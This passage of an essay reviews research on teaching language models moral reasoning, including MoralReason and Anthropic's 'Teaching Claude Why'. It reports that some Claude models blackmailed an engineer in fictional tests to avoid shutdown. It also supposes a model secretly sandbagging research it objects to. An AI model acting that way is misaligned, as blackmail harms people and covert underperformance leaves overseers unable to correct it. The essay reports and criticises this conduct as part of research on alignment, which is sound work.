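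*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) used dilemmas in ordinary language instead of games. In one of them, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. An and Du had Claude reason through each dilemma according to utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Claude chose to kill the man under utilitarianism and refused under the other two theories. They then rewarded a smaller model for choosing what Claude had chosen under one theory, with a bonus for using that theory's vocabulary.

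They tested the smaller model on 50 new dilemmas without mentioning any theory. The scores for the three theories add up to 1. Training on utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score from 0.21 to 0.96. Training on deontology raised the deontological score from 0.21 to 0.66, but it fell as training continued. Training on virtue ethics didn't raise the virtue ethics score above its initial 0.59.

The smaller model learned something it could apply to new cases. But An and Du report the best score from any point in training, and they picked it using the same 50 dilemmas, which inflates the results. The target was also Claude's idea of each theory. A utilitarian could object that if an army kills wounded men, fewer enemies will surrender. Researchers would need answers from utilitarians to learn whether a model had picked up utilitarianism or a caricature of it.

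### Teaching reasons

In tests with fictional scenarios, some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed an engineer after learning that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation. Across three tests, including blackmail, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried examples in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice in line with Claude's constitution. These examples worked as well as the best ones about temptation and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great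 deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

Training on cases that resembled the tests also did little to improve the model's behaviour in a broader audit, whereas training on advice did improve it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

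The utilitarian model that always cooperated may help explain these results. A model that sees only refusals to blackmail could learn not to threaten engineers, or to refuse whenever a message mentions an affair. Giving reasons with the examples leaves fewer lessons the model could draw from them. This is only a guess, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They did most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller models, and their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct. They found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. These models may have learned facts about a character without fully adopting its values.

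Anthropic's released models show that good behavior learned in training can fail to carry over to different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 showed no misconduct in the tests, though Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test.

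A model that has learned to reason about ethics might also disagree with the people it works for. If it thought a research task was wrong, it might secretly do the work badly instead of refusing. A nurse who objects to a procedure can tell the hospital and step aside, but if she pretends to help and does the job badly, nobody can correct her or learn from her objection. So even a model with good moral judgement could be dangerous if it acted on that judgement in secret.

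### What agreement and success can show

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) also compares models' moral judgements with people's, looking at both the verdicts and the values behind them. In one experiment, a model receives a list of 60 values, each with a weight from 0 to 1, and uses it to judge someone's behaviour. This could make a model's answers more like those of a particular group, but somebody has to supply the weights. Mary, who gave the flat to her brother, would give loyalty a higher weight than Ruth would.

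In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. This shows that people like the model's advice, but not that the advice is better, since readers may simply be responding to a warm and fluent style.

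Agreement among many models on a moral question is weaker evidence than several laboratories getting the same measurement, because the models learned from much of the same human writing. Some also learn from each other, as An and Du's model learned from Claude. People's moral views may become less independent too. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether conversations with a model can change people's moral views for weeks and affect their decisions about real issues. If they can, future surveys will partly reflect what chatbots have told people. Agreement among models would be stronger evidence if they were trained without moral philosophy, as Campolo proposes, especially if they had learned from different sources.

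Successfully giving a model a value is not evidence that the value is right. Tennant and colleagues taught a model to play selfishly with the same method they used to teach the moral strategies. An and Du used their method to push one copy of a model towards killing the wounded soldier and another towards sparing him, and the two choices can't both be right. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether Anthropic's constitution is correct, and their method might work just as well with a constitution that most people would reject.

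These experiments are still useful to a developer who has already chosen a target, because they show what a model learns from it. If her utilitarian model cooperates even when defecting would produce a larger total payoff, she knows the training went wrong. She could fix it by adding games in which cooperation lowers the total, but she couldn't learn from those games whether the total is what matters.
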